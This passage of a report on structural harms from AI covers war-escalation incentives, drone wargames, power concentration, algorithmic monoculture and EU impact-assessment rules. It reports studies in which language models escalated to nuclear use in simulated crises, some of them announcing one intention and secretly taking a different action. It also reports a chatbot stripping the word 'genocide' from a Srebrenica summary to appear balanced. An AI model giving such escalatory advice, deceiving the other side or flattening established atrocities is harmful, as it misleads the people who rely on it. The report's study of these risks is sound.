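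*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a review of these dangers, also covers miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of war, and concludes that the effect of AI on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. An assessor could sensibly start with those capabilities, since a new system matters much less if both sides remain confident that their missiles would survive a first strike.

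### Less time to decide

Military writers distinguish two ways a crisis can get worse without anybody wanting it to. According to NDU Press (2023), accidental escalation follows from events that nobody intended. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally without realising how threatening its action will seem to the other side. Inadvertent escalation is closer to structural harm because every system involved may have worked as intended.

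A system can make conflict more likely by making attacks faster. Suppose a government needs 20 minutes to check whether a warning of attack is real. If a rival's new weapons could arrive in 15, the government has to decide before it has finished checking, hand part of the decision to a machine, or wait and risk losing its forces. All three are reasonable responses to a rival's faster weapons, but the first two make a mistaken war more likely.

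For the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a wargame, an exercise in which people play the decision-makers in an imagined conflict. They warn that machine decisions could cause inadvertent escalation, partly because of their speed, and partly because people are inexperienced with such systems and machines understand situations differently from humans. A wargame can reveal a route to escalation that planners had missed. But without a matching game played at human speed, nobody can tell how much the machines contributed.

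*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in charge of any nuclear launch. That promise is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that the person in control will have enough time to decide, and it doesn't cover advice. RAND's paper on AI and nuclear war points out that an AI system could advise people about escalation without any connection to the launchers.

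Cyber operations create a different problem because the victim may not know who attacked or why. If AI makes it easier to break into a rival's networks without leaving evidence, a state can break an agreement with little risk of punishment, so other states have less reason to trust its promises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a "cybersecurity dilemma", in which states feel pressure to get inside one another's networks before a crisis begins. A state may do this only to get early warning of an attack, but a rival that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell whether it is meant for surveillance or for sabotage, such as cutting off the power.

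### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

A government may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon calls this preventive war and considers it more common than war over a first-strike advantage.

In his model, the prize yields a benefit every year. Suppose the benefit from the whole prize is worth 1 this year and each later year's benefit is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, so that owning the prize for ever is worth 10. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have an 80 per cent chance from next year. War would reduce B's payoff by 1.

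- If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus 1, which is 4.
- If B waits, A can offer it the entire prize this year, worth 1. From next year A will offer only enough to stop B fighting, which is a fifth of 10, minus 1, or 1. Because that value arrives a year later, it is worth 0.9 today, for a total of 1.9.

B does better by fighting, even though A has offered everything it has this year. A could promise to remain generous, but B has no reason to believe A will keep that promise once A is stronger. B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack from A. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause both preventive wars and wars over first-strike advantages.

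A government that expected a rival's AI programme to bring lasting superiority would be in B's position. Even a wrong forecast could make an attack more attractive, so a company or minister who exaggerates how soon AI will bring dominance may add to the danger.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this problem into a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. States would deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. In Fearon's terms, the threat is meant to keep A's chance of winning from reaching 80 per cent, so that B would not need to fight a larger war.

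Critics have questioned whether a rival could detect such a bid in time, and whether states would agree on what counts as one. The model suggests further difficulties. Fearon assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but sabotage might only delay an AI programme and leave B facing the same choice two years later. If A expects sabotage, it has reason to hide its programme, which makes B's estimates less accurate. Sabotage could also start the war B hoped to avoid, if A treats a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

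A gentler remedy that Fearon mentions is for a rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength, which may benefit the state itself. European powers did this when they let rivals take compensating territory. A state with superior AI could share access to it or accept limits on its military use. But rivals would find these concessions harder to check than a border, and the state could withdraw access later.

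### What officers did after losing a drone

The effect of cheaper weapons is easier to test than the effect of a future AI programme, because drones already exist and researchers can ask officers how they would use them. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave national security professionals a crisis scenario in which somebody shoots down an American military aircraft. He told some groups, chosen at random, that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

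In a wargame described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, none of the groups that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every group that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg also checked these findings with a survey experiment. In a real case that fits the pattern, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, at a very tense time, and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the aircraft having no crew, although a single case can't show what would have happened if Americans had died.

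This is good news about escalation, but drones may also cause more incidents. In Lin-Greenberg's theory, leaders use force more readily when they risk no lives, so disputes become more frequent and less intense. The wargames started after the shootdown, so they tested only the intensity of disputes, not their frequency.

Using drones instead of crewed aircraft could make each shootdown less likely to start a war but make shootdowns more frequent, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that crewed flights lead to two shootdowns a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. The expected number of wars is then 0.2 a decade. If drones cut that chance to 2 per cent but lead to ten shootdowns a decade, the expected number is still 0.2. An assessor therefore needs the number of missions as well as the results of the wargames.

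Drones may also make it harder to send a warning. Fearon explains that a signal of resolve is informative only if a less determined state would hesitate to send it. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that some participants in Lin-Greenberg's research chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. A government with only uncrewed aircraft might have to do something more dangerous to convince a rival that it was serious.

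Military Times also asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way to losing a drone. Restraint by only one side in a crisis may not be enough to prevent conflict.

### When language models play the leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. The nations interacted for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all of which are now several generations old. Most of the models escalated even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

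In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the crises. No model made a concession or surrendered, though these options were always available. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum.

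GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the scenarios' other differences. Still, testing only open-ended crises would have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

The high rate of nuclear use is less informative than it sounds, because a model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been playing well. The rules generally gave territory to the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a side with enough territory won the game. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

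Jensen and colleagues used a much larger test, with no game to win. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and gave every version to eight models five times. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, and most of these choices were threats. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

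Language can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. A ministry that tested a model once, in one language, could easily misjudge its advice.

These studies all test how a language model behaves, not whether a technology changes governments' incentives. The sensors and uncrewed weapons in Fearon's model would close the bargaining range even if every defence ministry banned language models. A language model that recommends nuclear strikes in a simulation has no effect on war if nobody uses it for advice.

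The two problems could occur together when governments choose AI advisers. In Payne's open-ended wargames, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models, while Claude escalated steadily and won every game it played. A ministry that chose between them by these results would have picked the more aggressive model. If a rival government did the same, both would receive more aggressive advice, even though each had chosen the model that performed best in the games.

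Wargames with human players could test incentives more directly. Researchers could give two groups of officers the same crisis and tell only one group that the rival can track most of their missile launchers. If that group puts more missiles on alert, or more often hands over launch authority or recommends striking first, that would be evidence that tracking creates the pressure the theory predicts. Officers in a game don't face real consequences, but they are much closer to the people whose incentives matter.

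### Checking whether help makes a conflict worse

Most wars don't involve nuclear powers, and many AI systems used in war zones have civilian purposes. These civilian systems can be assessed with a method called conflict sensitivity, which aid workers developed after well-meant aid had worsened conflicts in countries such as Rwanda and Sri Lanka. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) summarises the method. Assessors study the conflict, work out how their project would affect it, and then adjust the project so that it does not add to the conflict. They look for "dividers", which set groups against each other, and "connectors", which hold them together.

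In an invented example, an aid agency uses AI software that correctly ranks villages by hunger. Nearly all the hungriest villages belong to one of two groups that fought each other ten years ago, so that group gets nearly all the grain. The other group decides that the agency has taken sides. The free grain also lowers prices at the one market where farmers from both groups still trade, and the market closes. Software that worked as intended has strengthened a divider, the hostility between the groups, and removed a connector, their shared market. The agency might do better to explain its criteria publicly and buy the grain at that market.

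Kryshtal applied the idea to what chatbots write. He tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in 90 conversations each, set in places such as Myanmar, Ukraine and the Balkans. Another AI model scored the conversations from 1 to 10, using a rubric calibrated against the judgements of two peacebuilding practitioners. A score of 7 or more counted as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 6 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 47 per cent for Grok 4.

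The worst results came when users asked for "balance" about atrocities for which courts had already established responsibility. Five of the nine configurations failed on these requests at least 80 per cent of the time. When one user asked Grok 4 to make a summary of the Srebrenica genocide more neutral, it removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among others. A test that rewards a chatbot for treating two sides equally could count this as good behaviour.

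Whether such a failure is a structural harm depends partly on the specification. A chatbot that rewrites a summary as requested may be working as intended, whereas one that fails to recognise an ethnic slur has made a mistake. Kryshtal measured the text, not its effect on a conflict, so his results don't answer the question in his title. The conversations were also synthetic and in English. The design appears to have produced only 15 conversations of each type per model, so one conversation changes those rates by almost 7 percentage points. The test is best used to choose which models to keep out of sensitive work while researchers study the effects on readers.

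### When better surveillance keeps the peace

There is a good case that some of the same technology prevents wars. If sensors let both sides see an attack coming, the attacker loses the benefit of surprise. In the earlier example, *p* might fall to 0.52 and *q* might rise to 0.48. With costs still at 0.10, the bargaining range would run from 0.42 to 0.58, which is wider than before AI.

Surveillance can also correct mistaken confidence. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to things Japan knew about its own forces that Russia did not. Japan couldn't reveal its plans without weakening them, and Russia refused to make real concessions because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Better Russian intelligence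 might have led to a deal. But it might also have helped Russia attack first, so the benefit of surveillance depends on what else the information makes possible.

How often a surveillance system updates may determine whether it helps more with checking a treaty or with planning an attack. A satellite that photographs a region once a day can count mobile launchers, which helps to check a treaty. It is of little use for targeting them, because a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be hundreds of kilometres away by the next day. If the system updates every two minutes, the launcher can move only about 1.3 kilometres between updates. More frequent updates would therefore improve the count slightly but make an attack much easier.

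Accurate weapons let a state destroy one target instead of a whole district, which may give the victim less reason to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the related claim that people's response to an attack depends on what it destroys. But a weapon accurate enough to spare a district may also be accurate enough to destroy a missile silo, which would increase the advantage of striking first.

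A weapon that makes war more likely could also make it less destructive. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies to deter one another and any war is still destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. An assessor should therefore estimate how bad a war would be as well as how likely it is. Relying on the model's prediction of short wars would be reckless when both sides have nuclear weapons.

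### Signs that appear before a war

Wong and colleagues recommend evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and of new operating concepts, meaning the ways in which armed forces plan to use them. The distinction is useful because the same drone could patrol a border or wait beside a rival's missile base. These indicators can change years before any fighting:

| Indicator | Worrying change | Innocent explanation to rule out |
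|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Leaders would have less time between detecting an attack and its arrival than they need to check it | Faster checking has made up the difference |
| Tracking of nuclear forces | Sensors update often enough to guide a strike on moving launchers | Coverage is too patchy to threaten most of them |
| Alert posture | The rival keeps more missiles ready to fire | An exercise or an unrelated crisis |
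| Cost per mission, in money and lives | Costs fall and the number of missions near the rival rises | Uncrewed missions have merely replaced crewed ones |
| Doctrine | The rival plans to launch on warning, or lets lower-ranking officers launch | The change was planned before the system existed |

Warning time and tracking help estimate the first-strike advantage, and cost per mission gives a rough idea of *c* and *k*. Alert posture and doctrine are evidence of how the rival has responded, so they come closest to showing a change in incentives. This evidence is most convincing if the rival's posture and doctrine change soon after it learns about the system, and those of similar states that the system can't reach don't change.

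Some indicators are ambiguous even when the data are good. A rival that sends more submarines to sea may be preparing to attack, or it may be protecting its missiles so that it doesn't have to fire them early. The submarines could reduce the advantage of striking first, whereas keeping more missiles ready for immediate launch would increase the danger from a false alarm. An assessor should therefore record what the rival did, not only how active its forces were.

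Much of this information is secret. Outsiders can read published doctrine, watch military exercises and buy satellite photographs, but they usually can't find out how long a president would have to decide. Defence ministries can, and they may be the only ones to carry out such an assessment, since civilian AI laws often exempt military systems. But a ministry may also want to buy the system, which could bias its assessment. A second team that plays the rival, and is judged on how well it predicts the rival's response, would have a reason to look for evidence that the system makes conflict more likely.

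## Assessing who gains and loses power

Buying software can shift power even when the buyer, unlike most governments buying weapons, isn't knowingly trying to gain it. A city that buys software to process housing grants may think it is only saving time, but the purchase can change who makes decisions, who can object to them and who has to answer for them.

For an assessor, power is the ability to decide, to refuse and to hold others to account. Suppose a city employs 40 caseworkers to award emergency housing grants. They decide who qualifies, they can refuse to follow an absurd instruction, and a court can make them explain their decisions. The city then buys a system whose recommendations they nearly always accept. The supplier's engineers now largely decide how much doubt justifies turning an applicant down, and nobody at the city can tell a rejected tenant why she got nothing.

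Suppose a panel of experts agrees with 90 per cent of the caseworkers' old decisions and 90 per cent of the system's, and both have the same error rates for every ethnic group. The accuracy and fairness scores are the same as before, because testers calculate them by comparing decisions with the right answers, regardless of who made the decisions. A more accurate system might even shift power faster, since staff would have less reason to question it.

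Legal rules can miss the same change. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that rules modelled on product safety focus on particular uses, after developers have made the important design choices. Rules based on individual rights help people whose rights have been violated, but do little about a general shift in who controls information. The paper proposes tracking five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) among people, the state, businesses and AI systems. The list helps assessors look beyond money, but treating AI systems as holders of power could distract them from the people behind those systems, such as the supplier's engineers who chose the threshold in the housing example.

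### Large suppliers and the cost of leaving

AI tends to favour large suppliers because much of the cost comes before the first sale. Suppose a supplier spends £50 million building a model and £1 on computing for each decision. If customers use it for 100 million decisions, each one costs £1.50 in total. A rival with the same costs but only a million decisions would have to charge £51 to cover them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas each new human expert needs years of training. They expect this to draw investment towards businesses that rely on AI.

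A market with many sellers may still depend on very few companies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify three places where somebody could cut off or restrict a government's access to advanced AI: the supply of chips, the cloud companies that run the models, and the developers that control them. The city might compare ten grant-processing products without realising that they all use the same model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, reduce dependence on developers and cloud companies, though not on chip makers. But public bodies often prefer a product with technical support and contractual guarantees.

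Once the city has bought a system, the cost of switching gives the supplier more power. Suppose a rival would charge £1 million a year, but moving the records, retraining staff and adapting other software would cost £3 million. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier can charge almost £1.6 million a year before the city would save money by switching. The city is also in a weak position to refuse other changes, such as a model update it dislikes.

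The city may also become unable to process grants without any AI system. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the skills it requires and so make the machines more necessary. If the city stops training caseworkers, in a few years it may have nobody who can process a grant by hand. It would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would stop the grants.

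Handing over work does not always mean handing over power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). For example, a city could delegate most of its grant processing to an AI system and still be able to stop using it if the city stores its records in a format other suppliers can read and processes one week's grants by hand every year.

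### Values that come with the product

Developers write rules, which some call a constitution, that affect what advice their models give, how they frame sensitive subjects and which requests they refuse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government buying a model for its abilities also imports the developer's values. They compare this with GPS, which the United States controls. A country would notice if it lost access to GPS, but a government may never notice that a model's default settings are influencing the advice its citizens get.

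For example, a tenant might ask the city's chatbot whether she can withhold rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. The developer has made the model cautious about legal questions, so it tells her to consult a lawyer. The council would have wanted it to mention the city's free mediation service. The answer is accurate and the model is following its rules, but no elected councillor decided that it should refer tenants to a lawyer instead of the mediation service.

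The council can often change such defaults through written instructions or further training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect the defaults to matter most where buyers lack the skill or authority to change them. Several countries could share one adapted open-weight model, but somebody would still have to decide whose values to put in it. The researchers also cite experiments in which representative groups of the public drafted the rules. The resulting models were about as safe as those with developers' rules and showed less bias. This suggests the public can write workable rules, though residents of another city might want different ones.

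An assessor could put 200 real questions from residents to the product as delivered and compare the answers with the council's policies. The assessor would then ask whether anybody at the council had approved each difference. The hardest cases are questions the council has no policy on, because the developer's default then becomes the policy without anyone discussing it.

### One model, ten employers

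Institutions that use the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model, all ten reject the same 20 per cent.

Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, and a good applicant still passes eight of the ten checks on average. A tester who examined the employers one at a time would find no difference. The table shows what happens between the two extremes if different models make independent errors:

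| Different models among the ten employers | Good applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

The figure of one in ten million is too low for human recruiters, because they often share prejudices. If one good applicant in 100 had something on their CV that put off every recruiter, at least 1 per cent would be rejected everywhere even without software, though 1 per cent is still far below 20 per cent.

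*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a real case from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm was rejected from job after job, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Sharing a model can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking available to both. The paper proves that under certain conditions each firm does better by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if both ranked the candidates themselves.

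This is possible because a second, independent ranking can correct a mistake in the first. Suppose there are three candidates, and the shared software ranks the best one first 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for each firm's own judgement. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to represent ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the best candidate goes unhired 12.3 per cent of the time when both firms use the software and 11.6 per cent when both use their own judgement. The difference is small, but if the best candidate is worth much more than the others, the more accurate software leaves the firms worse off even though it works as intended.

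In a later paper, Raghavan and Hedden are less worried about monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. They note that the concern about exclusion usually assumes each firm hires everyone above a fixed score. On that assumption, more people would pass somewhere if the firms used independent models, so there would have to be more jobs. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many models the firms use. Even if the firms share a model, someone who comes second at one may well get the job at the next. The ten-employer example therefore better describes initial CV screening or lending, where approving one person need not mean refusing another.

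They also doubt that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available model were extremely biased against some group, a shared model would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no model were that biased, a shared model could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. They accept that several independent models can bring more information to a decision, though firms might get the same benefit by combining them into one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the overall loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but it leaves open whether the same holds in other market models.

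These mathematical arguments cover how many people get jobs and how good they are at them, but leave out some of what matters for power. An applicant rejected by a shared model can't escape it by applying elsewhere, and the model's supplier can change applicants' prospects at ten firms with one adjustment. Hedden and Raghavan argue, however, that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions. A shared model could therefore make it easier to hold someone to account if regulators can inspect it.

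### When institutions need people less

People also have power because institutions need them. A strike by the city's 40 caseworkers stops the grants, but if software does the same work under four supervisors, a strike by those four may only delay the difficult cases.

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to satisfy the public.

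The closest historical comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens and tends to be less responsive to them. A government with automated security forces also has less need for the consent of soldiers, who can refuse to act against a crowd. Each purchase of an automated system may look sensible, and an organisation that holds back may lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this trend could end with humanity permanently losing control of its future, or even going extinct.

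They also explain why taxing the profits from AI to pay everybody an income might make things worse. This would protect living standards but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, disputes much of this. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and other assets and receive income from them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers to warn them. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. They add that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

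In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter writing as one of the authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems such as arms races. The commenter is uncertain, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the last few powerful people would lose control too. An assessor doesn't have to settle that, because both sides accept that most people could lose influence to those who own capital or run governments. The Alignment Forum notes acknowledge that this could happen through ordinary competition, without anyone trying to seize power. That would be a structural harm even if the powerful few kept control.

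Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people's ability to organise against the decline. He expects interpretation, protest and conflict to send events in several directions, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable. But strikes and refusals to cooperate work because somebody needs the people involved, so resistance may be much less effective if it comes late.

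For each AI system, an assessor can ask who could once stop the institution that deploys it by refusing to work, pay or comply, and whether they still can. Testing a single product cannot settle questions about society as a whole.

### Five indicators and their weaknesses

Several measurements can show power moving within a particular market or institution:

| Indicator | Worrying sign | How it can mislead |
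|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | A few suppliers make most of the sales | Apparent competitors may resell the same model |
| Cost and time of switching | Both rise after the purchase | Estimates are unreliable until somebody tries to leave |
| Rate at which staff overrule the system | It falls although the system makes as many errors as before | Staff may overrule it less because it has improved |
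| Successful appeals | Fewer people get a wrong decision changed | People may not know they can appeal, or may give up |
| Share of decisions from one model | It rises across a whole sector | Different models may still make the same errors |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Ten sellers with 10 per cent each give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. If the ten sellers all use one developer's model, the market for the product scores 1,000 and the market for the underlying model scores 10,000. An assessor should calculate both, and do the same for cloud services if the supplier will reveal which service it uses.

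How often staff overrule a system means little unless the assessor also knows how often the system is wrong. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and staff overrule 2 per cent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. Staff may also have reasons not to overrule the system, like the doctors who followed NarxCare's scores because they feared for their licences. The assessor could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into copies of old cases and count how many the staff reject. Staff who know about the test will probably be more alert than usual, so it is likely to overstate how many errors they normally catch.

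Appeals need a similar check. Imagine that the city refuses 10,000 grants, 100 people appeal and 40 win. A success rate of 40 per cent could mean that the appeals process works well or that the original decisions are poor. If reviewers check a random 200 of the 9,900 refusals that nobody appealed and find 20 wrong, about 990 people were probably refused a grant wrongly and never appealed. People who do appeal may still struggle to challenge the decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that a court can question an official, but a supplier may be able to keep its model secret on commercial grounds. They add that courts and auditors designed their procedures for the number of decisions people can make, not for millions.

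To find out whether different models make the same errors, the assessor can compare the share of good applicants whom all employers reject with the share expected if the models' errors were independent. If ten employers each reject 20 per cent of good applicants, and all ten reject the same 5 per cent, their errors overlap heavily. Some of that overlap may exist because certain people are hard to judge, so the assessor needs the same figure for human recruiters.

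Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader indicators, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws, but give no measurements for them. The expert survey of late 2025, in which power centralisation was the second most common concern, recorded opinions about power rather than changes in it. Assessors will often have to collect the figures themselves. They should start before the purchase, because a city that first counts its overruled recommendations two years later has no earlier figures for comparison.

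### When AI spreads power

Cheap AI can also strengthen people who had little power. A plumber with no office staff can prepare a bid for a council contract. A tenant can find the rule that entitles her to a grant and write a convincing appeal. An audit office that used to read 200 refusals a year might read all 10,000. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that lower costs could make new kinds of institution possible. Kulveit and colleagues want to develop AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

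AI tools could bring large gains, but equal access to them does not guarantee equal benefits. If an assistant saves three hours on each legal letter, a tenant who sends one letter saves three hours, while a property company that sends 5,000 saves 15,000. Whether this strengthens the tenant's position against the company depends on what limited each of them before. The tenant may have been unable to appeal without help, while the company may already have had all the lawyers it needed.

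People can also gain power over one party while losing it to another. The plumber may win work from a national firm and come to depend on the company that sells the assistant. The assessor should therefore examine each relationship separately and compare places that adopted the system with similar places that did not:

| Question | Evidence that power is spreading | Evidence that it is concentrating |
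|---|---|---|
| Do small firms gain? | They win more contracts and can change AI suppliers within weeks | They win more contracts, but one supplier raises its price and they can't leave |
| Do citizens gain? | People without lawyers correct more wrong decisions | Organisations with lawyers gain more from the same tools |
| Do staff keep their judgement? | They catch planted errors and can do the work by hand | They accept planted errors and can't work during an outage |
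| Do oversight bodies gain? | They find more faults and get them corrected | They write more reports, but suppliers withhold the records they need |

The last row matters because finding a fault is only part of accountability. An audit office that reads every refusal gains little power if the city can ignore its report. Much better evidence of accountability would be a case in which the auditors found a fault, the city told the supplier to fix it, and the supplier did so because the city could otherwise have left the supplier.

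## Extending impact assessments and acting on what they find

An impact assessment changes little unless people are required to carry it out, examine the right effects, and act on the findings. European Union law places duties of this kind on large online platforms, but most of the resulting reports contain little about harm from systems that work as intended.

### Public debate in the Digital Services Act

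The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires these companies to assess risks to society from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".

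The article doesn't limit this to malfunction or abuse. It also covers a feed that ranks posts exactly as its engineers intended and, as a result, rewards parties for attacking one another. The article doesn't mention polarisation, but growing hostility between voters could clearly count as a negative effect on civic discourse.

The article covers power in less depth. It requires companies to consider media pluralism, but not how much small firms or public bodies depend on them. It almost entirely omits incentives for war. It includes public security, which could cover riots that spread through a social network, but a government's fear of losing its missiles has little to do with social networks.

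Companies have to repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, which may include changing how they rank posts.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do, and it must justify rejecting any recommendation.

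An auditor could therefore give a negative opinion to a company that had ignored its ranking's effect on political hostility. But the auditor has no standard to apply, because Articles 34 and 35 don't specify how much hostility is too much, how to measure it or which counterfactual to use.

### What other instruments leave out

The EU's AI Act also regulates "systemic risk" but defines it more narrowly. The definition, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so it excludes an ordinary feed-ranking algorithm, however many people it affects. For models that qualify, the definition includes foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole". The Act's introductory text gives effects on democratic processes as an example, so polarisation by a leading chatbot could count.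 A shift in power could also count, although it isn't among the examples.

Developers who sign the code of practice for these models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to covering a chatbot's effects on public opinion. But a chatbot that gives a million people the same balanced summary isn't manipulating anyone, even if it narrows what they argue about.

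The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't require anyone to assess a military system that tracks missile launchers. Academics do regard such risks as systemic. Uuk and colleagues sorted the risks described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories, including democracy, power and warfare, but they didn't judge how plausible each risk was.

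Article 27 of the Act will require public bodies, and some companies, to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The city's software for housing grants would probably qualify. The city would have to describe who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. This would help a tenant who was wrongly refused a grant. But the article doesn't require the city to consider whether it could leave its supplier, or how many other cities use the same model.

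Human oversight may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a British guide for organisations that adopt AI, cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations. In 90 per cent of the cases where judges overrode the algorithm, they made the outcome more biased. An assessment that lists human oversight as a safeguard should include evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes.

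Other instruments fill some of these gaps. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so its scope includes both public debate and concentrated power. But it is voluntary, and the treaty it supports excludes national defence. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance on assessing effects on individuals and society. It is also voluntary, so an organisation can leave polarisation out of its assessment.

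Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is compulsory only for federal bodies that automate administrative decisions, so it wouldn't apply to a news feed or a weapon. Its method of setting safeguards is worth copying, though. A questionnaire places each system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, so officials know before they start what a high score will require.

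### What the platforms reported

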